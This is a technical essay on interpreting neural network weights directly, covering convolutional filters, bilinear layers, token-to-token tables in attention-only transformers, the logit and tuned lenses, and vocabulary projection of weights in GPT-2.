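The convolutional network lost more than 30 percentage points on shuffled CIFAR-10 photographs and ended up slightly worse than the fully connected one. A convolutional layer uses the same small filter to look for a local pattern everywhere in the image. This design assumes that pixels depend mainly on their neighbors and that the statistics are similar in all parts of an image. Krizhevsky and colleagues call these assumptions strong and mostly correct. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains that a method ignoring pixel order has to search for patterns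 among all possible images, including images of random pixels.

These assumptions can greatly reduce the number of training examples a network needs. Li and colleagues study the task of deciding whether the first half of an image's numbers has a larger sum of squares than the second half. For an image of d numbers, a fully connected network with standard training needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a convolutional network can learn the task from a fixed number, whatever the image's size. For a 32 × 32 color image, d is 3,072 and d² is over 9 million, though the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not an exact count.

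Convolution also makes the filters easier to draw. The software stores each filter as a small grid, and neighboring entries always multiply neighboring pixels. An analyst who has never seen the list of pixel positions can therefore draw the shapes correctly, but won't know their orientation or which channel is which color. A square grid has 8 possible orientations, including mirror images, and three channels have 6 possible orders, so there are 48 possible versions of the picture. For AlexNet, an analyst could not tell left from right from the weights even in principle, because Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained it on mirrored copies of the photographs.

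So with convolution, part of the mapping does come with the model, because the designers knew the inputs would be images and chose a suitable architecture before training.

### Image statistics in the filters

Someone who has shuffled images but not the list of positions can often rebuild the list. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, used the fact that nearby pixels tend to have related brightness. They calculated the correlation ρ between every two pixels across a set of images and turned it into a distance:

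D = √(−log |ρ|)

An algorithm called Isomap then linked each pixel to its closest neighbors, measured longer distances along chains of these links, and laid all the pixels out on a plane. On images of 27 × 27 pixels, the typical error was 9.25 pixels with 10 images, 1.68 with 100 and 1.13 with 2,000. The layout could come out rotated or mirrored, so the researchers corrected for this before measuring the error. In *Self-Organizing Maps for the Reconstruction of Images in Pixel Permuted Image Stacks*, Price, Kott and colleagues (2026) rebuild color images from similarly shuffled sets without knowing what the images show.

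Both methods need images. But first-layer weights also contain information about which pixels vary together. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on randomly labeled images, so there was no real task to learn. They computed the covariance of the filters, a table of how much each pair of weights varies together from one filter to another, and compared it with the same kind of table for pixels in patches of the training images.

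Maennel and colleagues prove that the two tables have the same principal directions (the patterns along which the numbers vary independently) if the inputs follow a normal distribution centered on zero and the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The argument resembles the one about shuffled pixels: any rotation that leaves the statistics of the inputs unchanged must also leave the statistics of the trained weights unchanged. Real photographs don't follow a normal distribution, but on CIFAR-10 the directions still matched closely. They also matched when the labels were real, and Maennel and colleagues suggest this is because a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels, contains almost no information about what is in the photograph.

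Training on random labels made a network learn a later task faster. To find out why, Maennel and colleagues replaced the trained first-layer filters of a small convolutional network with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance. This kept almost all of the gain from the trained filters. Those filters had therefore helped mostly because they reflected how pixels vary together.

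If this is right, an analyst might be able to unshuffle the filters of a fully connected network without any images, by applying the method of Le Roux and colleagues to correlations between weights. This would probably work less well than with images, because training preserves the principal directions but not their relative strengths. As a direction's strength in the images increases, its strength in the weights first rises and then falls. The analyst would also need many filters, because the match is hard to see in individual ones. Maennel and colleagues pooled the filters of 70 networks, with 64 filters each, to show it. If the developers had whitened the images, all directions in them would be equally strong, so by the same theorem the weights would have no preferred directions either. Even where the method worked, the analyst would have to assume that the inputs were images.

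Given these results, stripes like AlexNet's are good evidence that a network learned from natural images, but much weaker evidence about what it learned to do with them. Le Roux and colleagues note that nearby pixels are more strongly correlated than distant ones at many scales, and that this explains why quite different learning methods often arrive at Gabor-like filters, which are short sets of stripes that fade out at the edges.

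### Beyond the first layer

AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48. The 48 channels are the outputs of the first-layer filters on the same processor, so each weight multiplies a first-layer filter's response at some position instead of a color intensity. One could draw the 1,200 weights of a second-layer filter as 48 small gray squares, but a reader would need to know what each first-layer filter detects to interpret them.

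*Visualizing Weights* deals with this by showing the weights between neurons next to a picture of each neuron. The pictures come from feature visualization, in which an optimizer adjusts an image until it strongly activates the chosen neuron. The article calls these pictures "automatic variable names". In InceptionV1, an image network from Google, the pictures show that one neuron's weights make it respond to car windows above wheels. This method needs no dataset, but the optimizer has to run the network many times, so labeling hidden weights this way is not strictly weight-only. It also depends on the pixel grid, since the pixels have to be arranged as an image for people to recognize a wheel.

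A quicker option is to compress the many input channels to three and show those as red, green and blue. This shows whether the weights form tidy spatial patterns, but not what those patterns represent.

We can also calculate virtual weights across several layers by ignoring the nonlinear functions in between. These "expanded weights" connect a neuron to layers closer to the pixels. For one InceptionV1 neuron, they show that a group of connections together detect an absence of color in the center. But ignoring the nonlinear functions can also hide a connection completely. Suppose a is the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right, and a neuron detects a boundary with more texture on either side by adding ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a). Its output is the size of the difference. If we leave out the ReLUs, we get a − a = 0, as if texture had no effect on the neuron. *Visualizing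 Weights* reports this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

### Networks designed for reading weights

Pearce and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network. In a bilinear layer, each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, with no ReLU or similar function:

(w · x)(v · x)

This is a sum over pairs of inputs, in which the pair xᵢxⱼ has the coefficient wᵢvⱼ. With one such square table of coefficients for each neuron, the whole layer is a three-dimensional block of numbers, or third-order tensor. To find out what raises the score of the digit 5, say, one adds up the neurons' tables, each multiplied by the weight that connects its neuron to that score. The result is a single table Q. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same product, one can average the two matching entries and make Q symmetric. Linear algebra then allows one to write the score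 as

λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

where the vectors e are the eigenvectors of Q and the numbers λ its eigenvalues. The simple product x₁x₂, for instance, equals

½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

so its eigenvalues are ½ and −½. Unlike expanded weights, this rewriting is exact.

Pearce and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST. It first turns the 784 pixels into a vector of 512 numbers, so each digit has 512 eigenvectors, but only a few have eigenvalues that aren't close to zero. To view an eigenvector, they used the embedding weights to convert it back into 784 numbers, arranged in a 28 × 28 grid. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative ones are less clear, but tend to show features that would make the digit something else,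 such as an upward curve at the top right. When they retrained the network from new random starts, the leading eigenvectors from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

In the earlier example of the secret labeling rule, the network labeled an image by its similarity to one picture of a "1" or to that picture's negative. A single eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 0.19, was enough to show the rule, and the other eigenvalues were close to zero. However, the method does not work on the network in the original challenge, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and analyzed that instead.

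Pearce and colleagues also used the weights alone to make adversarial masks, patterns that cause mistakes when added to an image. For a chosen eigenvector of the digit 3, they calculated a mask that has a dot product of 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other leading ones. The mask did not look like a 3, but it made the network more likely to answer "3", and it lowered accuracy much more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled. They needed forward passes only to measure the mask's effect. For another network, trained without added noise, they confined the mask to pixels at the edge of the image that are active in fewer than 1% of samples, and choosing those pixels requires input statistics.

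The shuffled-pixel test shows which parts of this analysis depend on knowing the pixel positions. This network is fully connected, so shuffling the pixels would rearrange only the embedding weights. Q, its eigenvectors and its eigenvalues would stay the same, but the final pictures would look like noise. The masks would work as well as before, because one can add a mask to an image in whatever pixel order the network expects. An analyst who didn't know the pixel positions could therefore still use the weights to control the network, but couldn't tell that it detects the top stroke of a 5.

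Pearce and colleagues also studied a language model, a transformer with six bilinear layers and 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Without pixels to rely on, they needed meaningful inputs and outputs for a layer in the middle, and got these from sparse autoencoders that they had trained on the model's activations over about 150 million tokens. The layer's weights then showed how the autoencoders' features combine. In an example that they describe as cherry-picked, features for negative words such as "bad" combine with features for "not" to produce an output that promotes words such as "good". Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, approximated this output with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only cases where the output was active.

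The names of the features came from the text that activated them most, and the quality of the approximation depended on the autoencoder. In a model with 335 million parameters, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence on a dataset as a limitation for deep models. In shallow models, they can take the output directions straight from the unembedding.

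## Token-to-token tables in attention-only transformers

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, every matrix lies between the embedding and the unembedding, and the only nonlinear step is the softmax inside each attention head. Elhage and colleagues used this to rewrite these models entirely as tables whose rows and columns are tokens.

Their models typically have 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They add position vectors only when a head computes attention, so the residual stream starts as just the token's row of W_E.

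### Deriving the two tables

Let t₁, t₂, … be the tokens of a text, and let i be the current position. Each head adds a weighted sum of what it copies from the positions so far, and W_U turns the total into scores:

W_E[tᵢ] W_U + Σ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_E[tⱼ] W_V W_O W_U

The first sum runs over the heads and the second over positions. The term before the sums depends only on the current token, and it helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". In each of the other terms, everything after the coefficient aᵢⱼ is one row of a fixed matrix, the value-output table:

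W_E W_V W_O W_U

The table is the product of four matrices, with sizes 50,000 × 768, 768 × 64, 64 × 768 and 768 × 50,000, so it has one row and one column per token. The row for "keep" lists how much the head raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token if it attends fully to "keep".

The coefficients come from a second matrix of the same size, the query-key table:

W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ

Here the row is the current token, the column is a token that the head could attend to, and the entry (divided by 8, the square root of 64) is the attention score before softmax. Softmax turns the scores of the tokens in the text into coefficients that add to 1. W_E appears on both sides because both tokens being compared are input tokens. The table leaves out position, so it explains little about the few heads that attend mainly by position, such as to the previous token.

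Elhage and colleagues read the two tables together as skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the score of C. One of their examples is "keep … in mind". The query-key table has a large entry in row "in", column "keep", so the head attends from "in" to "keep". The value-output table has a large entry in row "keep", column "mind", which raises the score of "mind".

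The same head may also handle "keep … at bay", in which case it also promotes the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the current token can change how much the head copies from "keep" but not what it copies. Suppose that attending fully to "keep" adds 4 to the logit for "mind" and 3 to the logit for "bay", and that the head gives "keep" a coefficient of 0.5 after "in" and 0.4 after "at". Then "mind" gains 2 and "bay" gains 1.5 after "in", while "mind" gains 1.6 and "bay" gains 1.2 after "at". Other heads or the direct path may partly correct this. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables, and these would be hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

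Each of a head's two tables has 2.5 billion entries, although the head has fewer than 200,000 parameters of its own. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the algorithm is no mystery but nobody can hold all of it in mind. An entry near zero can also be misleading, since another head may already be performing that function.

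### The table as an exhaustive test

Multiplying by W_E does the same arithmetic as running part of the model, even though it looks like an operation on weights. The model's lookup of row k is equivalent to multiplying a vector that has a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere by W_E. Stacking these vectors for all 50,000 tokens gives the identity matrix, and multiplying that by W_E gives W_E.

So row k of W_E is what the first step of the model computes for token k. In a one-token text, a head has only one position to attend to, so that position's coefficient is 1. The head then adds W_E[k] W_V W_O to the stream, and W_U turns this into row k of the value-output table. The table therefore equals the results of running the head on all 50,000 one-token texts. (Normalization complicates this slightly, since Elhage and colleagues apply the first normalization step to the rows of W_E in advance, and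 the last step rescales the scores.) Likewise, the query-key table gives the results of testing every possible pair of tokens.

This analysis arguably does run a component on inputs, but nobody had to choose them because the list contains every token. The problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset, therefore can't arise. If a rare token makes a head do something strange, that token has a row in the table even if it appears in none of the researchers' texts.

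The list of 50,000 tokens covers every possible input only for components that read the embeddings directly. For a first-layer neuron, the same method multiplies W_E by w_in to give each token's direct effect on the neuron's input. A second-layer head reads a stream to which the first layer has already added information from other positions, so its possible inputs are not limited to those 50,000. Researchers often project such layers onto the vocabulary anyway.

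### Is a dataset just one more matrix?

*Weights & Activations*, a chapter of an online tutorial on interpretability, describes the difference between input-based and weight-based analysis as "an off-by-one error". The chapter is about tensor networks, which are models built entirely by multiplying arrays of numbers, such as the bilinear networks of Pearce and colleagues. In these models, a dataset is one more linear layer at the front.

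Suppose a matrix M turns 784 pixels into 10 scores, and a 1,000 × 784 matrix D holds 1,000 images, one per row. M has one row per pixel, and the product DM has one row per image. An analyst can apply the same linear algebra to both, but the results describe pixels for M and images for DM. For tokens, the input matrix in front of W_E is the identity, which is easy to overlook because it changes nothing.

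There is some support for this view in a method for comparing networks. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, measure the similarity of two tensor networks from their weights, partly because comparisons of behavior can miss mechanisms that only unusual inputs would activate. For multilinear models, the inner product of the weights equals the average inner product of the models' outputs on random inputs from a normal distribution. In the simplest case, with two matrices A and B and a random input x whose coordinates are independent and have variance 1, the average of (xA) · (xB) is

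Σ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ

Here a calculation without any data gives the same number as an experiment on inputs whose coordinates all vary equally. Text inputs don't vary this way, so a "data-free" comparison may still implicitly assume unrealistic inputs.

The algebra is right, but multiplying M by the identity matrix preserves all its information, while multiplying it by a dataset D can lose a great deal. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in all 1,000 images, its weights in M are multiplied by zero and have no effect on DM. A backdoor that reacts to that pixel would then be visible in M but not in DM. Similarly, a sample of text leaves out any row of W_E whose token never occurs in it.

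A vocabulary is a complete, finite list, while a dataset is a sample of sequences from a set too large to list. "Off by one" therefore describes the arithmetic well but not the evidence. The tables cover every token and every pair of tokens, but drawing conclusions about whole texts also requires reasoning about how a head combines several tokens.

### How much the copying test needs to know

The tables don't depend on what the tokens are called. For most heads in these models, a surprising amount of the analysis would still be possible without knowing the token names.

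Elhage and colleagues noticed that many heads mainly copy: attending to a token raises that token's own score. To detect this automatically, they used the eigenvalues of the value-output table. An eigenvector here is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of the same combination of scores, and the eigenvalue λ is that multiple. If λ is positive, the tokens in the combination raise their own scores on the whole. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes the resulting measure as

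Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|

This measure is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a typical random matrix, which has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' models were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with their inspection of the tables.

Take a vocabulary of just "cat" and "dog", and a head that adds 3 to the score of whichever it attends to:

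```
            cat  dog
    cat      3    0
    dog      0    3
```

The eigenvalues are 3 and 3, so the measure is 1. If we exchange the two names everywhere, in rows and columns alike, the numbers stay where they are. More generally, a reordering P of both lists turns a table M into P M Pᵀ, which always has the same eigenvalues. If we swap only the rows, though, each row now starts with a 0 or ends with one in the wrong place:

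```
             0    3
             3    0
```

The eigenvalues become 3 and −3, and the measure falls to 0. So running the test requires knowing which input row and which output column belong to the same token, but not what the token is. In practice, the matching comes from the convention of using the same token order in W_E and W_U.

The shortcut that makes the test affordable shows the same thing. Two matrices A and B can be multiplied in either order without changing the nonzero eigenvalues, so instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 table one can use a 64 × 64 matrix:

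W_O W_U W_E W_V

The vocabulary enters only through W_U W_E, which is the sum over all tokens of each token's column of W_U times its row of W_E. The tokens can be listed in any order without changing this sum, but each column must be paired with the row for the same token.

Other properties require even less information. Shuffling the rows and columns of a table separately doesn't change its singular values, which measure how strongly the table stretches different directions. In the example, they are 3 and 3 before and after the swap. The eigenvalues of W_V W_O don't involve tokens at all, and rotating the stream doesn't change them. An analyst without W_E or W_U could therefore still ask whether a head copies directions in the stream, though not whether it copies tokens.

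Describing what a head copies requires knowing the tokens, and sometimes also facts about the tokenizer or the world. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and then promote "alph". This makes sense given that their tokenizer stores the name as one token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. Another skip-trigram, "Israel … K nes", makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions.

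In Adhikari's experiment, the specific words hardly matter. A small model is given two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and has to output the name that occurred only once. Swapping the six names around in any of the 720 possible ways leaves the set of 60 training texts unchanged. One head of the trained model has a copying measure of 1 and the other 0.55. Because the names are interchangeable, "this head copies names" is as informative as any description that mentions John or Mary.

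Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, came close to testing how detecting copying differs from identifying the training data. He trained three small models to predict text character by character, one on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. He then gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 only their middle layers, without the embedding or unembedding. In all 15 runs, Claude's list of copying heads included the one Kundu had measured. Claude also named English as the training data in all 15 runs, which was right for only one of the three models.

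The language may still be recoverable. Kundu was repeating an earlier study by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on similar models, also from the middle layers alone. That study didn't control for lucky guesses, and the two studies used different networks. Still, the copying heads were easy to find in both studies, while the language was easy to find in only one.

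The eigenvalue test is not a definition of copying, as Elhage and colleagues themselves stress. Consider this table:

```
            -1    3
            -2    4
```

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so the measure is 1, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own score. Some heads observed in somewhat larger models copy a word's gender, number or tense instead of the word itself, and it isn't obvious whether a test for copying should count these.

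### Tokens that compete for attention

The main dispute about these tables is whether a one-layer model is a collection of skip-trigrams. Adhikari cites Buck Shlegeris's argument that such a model can do more than any collection of skip-trigrams, because a head's attention coefficients add up to 1, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others.

Suppose "keep" has an attention score of 4 and the only other token in the text has a score of 0. Softmax gives "keep" a coefficient of about 0.98. If we add a token with a score of 8, that coefficient falls to about 0.02 and "keep" adds almost nothing to the logit for "mind", even though the table entries for "keep … in mind" are the same in both texts.

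A head can use this competition to compute things that no sum of separate contributions could. Suppose a model has to judge four phrases, and should answer "+" after "very good =" and "not bad =", but "−" after "not good =" and "very bad =". If each word added a fixed amount to the score of "+" relative to "−", the total for the two positive phrases would equal the total for the two negative ones, since both pairs contain the same words. The first total would have to be above zero and the second below it, which is impossible. But two attention heads can solve the task:

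| Word attended to from "=" | Head 1: attention score | Head 1: promotes | Head 2: attention score | Head 2: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | −100 | nothing | 100 | nothing |
| not | 100 | nothing | −100 | nothing |
| good | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| bad | 0 | − | 0 | + |

Neither head attends to "=" itself. After "not bad", head 1 attends to "not" and adds nothing, while head 2 attends to "bad" and promotes "+". The word "not" therefore switches head 1 off, but someone who read the entries one at a time would conclude that it has no effect there, because it promotes nothing.

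Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that the attention a token receives depends on all the tokens available, but they don't pursue it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) remove this dependence in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* by leaving out softmax. Their layer then computes exactly a sum of pairwise effects between tokens, and they prove that it can represent any such sum if the embedding has as many dimensions as there are tokens. For that layer, reading the table's entries separately would be correct.

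Trained models do use the competition, at least on tasks where it helps. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model with two heads, trained on a task where the correct answer depends on which two of the tokens 1 to 4 appear in the text. The first head attends to 2 if it is there, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second head has the reverse order. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It does this only when there is no 2, so it promotes the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which it does only when there is no 1, so it promotes the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote.

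Adhikari's model is weaker evidence than it seems. Adhikari says that skip-grams can't solve the repeated-name task, but this is true only if they ignore position. Let p be what a name adds to its own score and q what it adds to any other name's. After A, B, B, the correct answer A scores p + 2q, B scores 2p + q and an absent name scores 3q. A beats B only if q is larger than p, and beats the absent name only if p is larger than q, so it can't beat both. If contributions can depend on position, skip-grams can solve the task if each of the first two names adds 1 to its own score and the third subtracts 1 from its own.

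Olah, who co-wrote the framework, accepted the main point and said he hadn't realized that competition could produce this behavior. He still thinks skip-trigrams are the right units, and compares them to proteins. A table of how strongly proteins bind to one another is useful as long as people using it remember that a protein that binds strongly can block one that binds weakly.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used these tables to make reliable statements about whole inputs for a very simple task. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head models to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. The query-key table shows that each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, and the value-output table shows that the head copies what it attends to.

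Running the models on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible texts gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. The researchers also proved a lower bound on accuracy by checking far fewer cases. A head's output is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to, so if no single smaller number can make the model answer wrongly, a mixture of them can't either. The researchers therefore only had to check texts with at most three different numbers. This guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3% and takes about four million times less computation. Proofs that used even less computation gave much weaker guarantees, and nobody has shown that the method works for models of realistic size.

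Even this proof needs some labels. An analyst could use the query-key table alone to order the 64 tokens by how much attention they attract. But if we rename every number n as 63 − n, the same network returns the smallest number, just as accurately.

Because tokens compete for attention, Shlegeris doubts that researchers can understand models without input statistics. A head might promote related nouns in news articles, but in Python code it might attend to programming keywords and add nothing to the output. Its table entries for nouns would look equally valid for both kinds of text. To learn that these entries matter only in news articles, an analyst would have to know that programming keywords appear in code.

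Olah replied that he mainly wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and that one of his biggest worries is explanations based on a narrow set of inputs. He once studied how language models do arithmetic using only arithmetic expressions. He found clear patterns, but they did not hold across the full range of training text, where the same components were often mostly doing other things. In the protein comparison, a list of which proteins block which others in practice is simpler than the table of binding strengths, but only the table can be used to predict what happens when an unusual combination of proteins comes together.

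These positions are closer than they look. The softmax rule and the tables (with the position terms) determine what a one-layer model does on any text, so the Python example shows only that one can't tell from a single entry when it will matter, not that the weights leave anything out. The largest entries can mislead for related reasons. Olah agrees that researchers should use the data to some extent, and that only a comparison with real text or some other standard separates useful skip-trigrams from mistakes. The entries that produce "keep … in bay" look no different from those that produce "keep … in mind", and a reader needs some knowledge of English to see that the first is an error.

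## Reading inner weights through the vocabulary

Researchers who project neurons from the middle of a language model onto the vocabulary often get lists of clearly related words, even though other layers change the residual stream before and after these neurons. To trust these lists, they must assume that a direction in the stream stands for the same tokens in the middle of the model as at the ends.

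### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, makes this assumption about activations. Let h be the stream after some layer, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be what the remaining layers add to it. The model's final scores are

Norm(h + F₁ + F₂ + …) W_U

where Norm is the last normalization step. The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers add:

Norm(h) W_U

In GPT-2, these scores move fairly steadily toward the final prediction from one layer to the next, and the early predictions are often wrong but plausible. For example, when the text ends in "GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer completes the word as "autoreceptor" and a later one as "autoregressive".

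Rotating the whole stream doesn't affect the lens, because W_U rotates with it, but the lens can fail if different layers use the same direction for different things. Suppose the earlier three-token model, with "cat" at (5, 0), "dog" at (0, 5) and "purrs" at (−5, −5), has two new neurons in successive layers instead of its original one. The first has an activation of 1 after "cat" and output weights (0, 1). Through W_U, this raises the score of "dog" by 5 and lowers that of "purrs" by 5. The second has input weights (0, 1) and output weights (−3, −4), so after "cat" it activates only because of the first. Together they add (−3, −3) to the stream, which raises "purrs" by 30 and lowers "cat" and "dog" by 15 each. The first neuron's overall effect is therefore to promote "purrs", although its output weights alone would promote "dog".

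Such arrangements may be less likely in real models because each layer only adds to the stream, so anything that later layers leave alone reaches W_U unchanged. Still, Zhang and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of vocabulary projection. They expect it to hold less well for the parts inside a layer than for the stream itself, and recommend using such readings to form hypotheses that other experiments can test.

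### Where the lens fails, and a repair that needs text

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the assumption fails badly in some models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

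The lens can also favor some tokens systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gives each token over a large sample of text, and compared these averages with those from the model's final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times as large as the other, differ by 0.0068 bits.

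Their repair, the tuned lens, adjusts the stream before applying W_U:

Norm(hA + b) W_U

Belrose and colleagues give each layer its own matrix A and vector b, which together they call a translator. The vector b accounts for the average of what the later layers add, which may be far from zero and which the logit lens leaves out. The matrix A accounts for changes in the directions along which activations vary, which drift from layer to layer and often change sharply at the last one. They trained each translator to reproduce the model's final predictions, using roughly 66 million tokens of text (250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each). The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in all the model families they tested, and with much less bias.

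Only A matters for reading weights, since b adds the same amount whatever a neuron does. An analyst could replace the product of w_out and W_U with

w_out A W_U

and so allow for the drift. But A comes from 66 million tokens of text, so the reading would no longer be data-free. It would still depend on the vocabulary as well, because the translator only prepares vectors for W_U and the names come from the tokenizer as before.

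An analyst might not have to train a new translator for every model. Belrose and colleagues took translators trained on the language model LLaMA-13B and used them on Vicuna, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On general text, their predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of conversations, the difference was not significant.

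### Why output weights come to resemble tokens

The way models learn helps explain why vocabulary projection works at all. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, work out what one training step does to the weights of an MLP. Suppose the model gives each token k a probability pₖ, and the correct next token is t. Write uₖ for token k's column of W_U. If we ignore normalization, the model's error falls fastest when the final stream moves in the direction

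u_t − Σ pₖ uₖ

which is toward the vector of the correct token and away from the average vector of the tokens the model expected. Because every layer adds directly to the stream, this direction is also part of the training signal for every MLP in the model. The training step adds some of it to the output weights of each neuron, in proportion to the neuron's activation.

In the three-token model, suppose "purrs" follows "cat" and the untrained model gives every token a probability of one third. The average of the three vectors is (0, 0), so the direction is (−5, −5). The original neuron's output weights, (−1, −1), point the same way. Over many training steps, a neuron's output weights accumulate the vectors of words that tended to follow when it was active, along with signals that reach it through later layers. A list of the tokens a neuron promotes therefore partly summarizes the training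 text.

Input weights develop differently, because each training step adds or subtracts copies of the vectors that the MLP received. In the middle of a model, these vectors are residual stream states rather than token embeddings, so there is less reason to expect the input weights to match particular words. Katz and colleagues also project these training signals onto the vocabulary. When they trained a model to answer "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for", the copied input corresponded to the token "team". This method needs a prompt to produce the training signal.

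Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, apply the projection to the output weights themselves, which they call value vectors. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output weights wᵢ, the MLP's direct effect on the scores is

a₁(w₁ W_U) + a₂(w₂ W_U) + …

The lists in brackets are fixed, and the input determines only how much of each to add. Suppose a neuron's list has the value 2 for "press", and an input gives the neuron an activation of 1.5. The score of "press" then rises by 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely relative to a token whose score did not change. Geva and colleagues found that many of these lists promote a concept people can recognize, and they used their findings to cut toxic output from GPT-2 by almost 50%. The reduction is better evidence than readable lists alone, because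 it shows that people can use such readings to change what the model writes.

### Extending the method to all weights

Dar and colleagues extend vocabulary projection to the weights that read from the stream. The model never multiplies these by W_U, so they need another justification. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding. Let E be this matrix in the form that turns a stream vector x into one score per token, xE. In GPT-2 medium, E has 1,024 rows and about 50,000 columns. Because it has more columns than rows, there are matrices E′ that undo it exactly:

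E E′ = I

One can insert this product anywhere without changing a calculation. The input that a neuron receives becomes

x · w_in = (xE)(E′w_in)

The first bracket expresses the stream as a list of token scores, and the second does the same for the neuron's input weights. So we can describe the neuron as comparing the two lists. The same step turns an attention head's matrices into token-to-token tables like those of Elhage and colleagues, but for a head in any layer.

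This identity holds for any matrix E with an inverse of this kind, even a random one, so it can't show by itself that the model's inner vectors have anything to do with words. Dar and colleagues must also assume that xE meaningfully describes the stream in every layer, and they cite the success of earlier projections as support.

In practice, they also don't use a true inverse. They replace E′ with the transpose of E, which simply gives the dot product of w_in with each token's embedding. The original neuron in the three-token model, with input weights (1, 0), shows the difference:

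| | "cat" | "dog" | "purrs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the neuron receives from the token | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Its input weights, by the transpose | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Its input weights, by the standard inverse (pseudo-inverse) | 2/15 | −1/15 | −1/15 |

The transpose shows exactly what the neuron would receive from each token's embedding, but it doesn't make the identity true. For "dog", xE is (0, 25, −25). Multiplying this by the transpose's list gives 125, while multiplying it by the inverse's list gives the correct value, 0.

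Dar and colleagues prefer the transpose to the pseudo-inverse because people can read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens. They tested how well each method preserves dot products when only the largest entries are kept. With random vectors and the top 1,000 entries, similarity to the true dot products was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse was better for much longer lists. The transpose was therefore chosen to make short lists informative, and it gives only an approximate account of what the model computes.

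They also leave out biases and LayerNorm, on the grounds that normalization changes the size of an update but not its direction. This is only roughly true, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and applies gains, but Dar and colleagues found that their projections of weights worked well without correcting for them. Without the biases, the lists don't show how strong an input must be to activate a neuron.

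### Word lists from GPT-2

In the resulting lists, one attention head in layer 20 of GPT-2 medium links prepositions to nouns, as in "on behalf", "under regime" and "during periods". A head in layer 19 links the first letter or first consonant of a word to its last piece, such as "G" to "vernment" (government) and "R" to "senal" (arsenal).

However, Dar and colleagues picked these heads by hand from 384. They also filtered some of their lists to keep only pairs in which both tokens occur in a collection of IMDB film reviews. For MLPs, they show random examples from the roughly 5% of neurons whose input and output lists share at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. The examples show that readable weights exist throughout the model, but not that most weights are readable.

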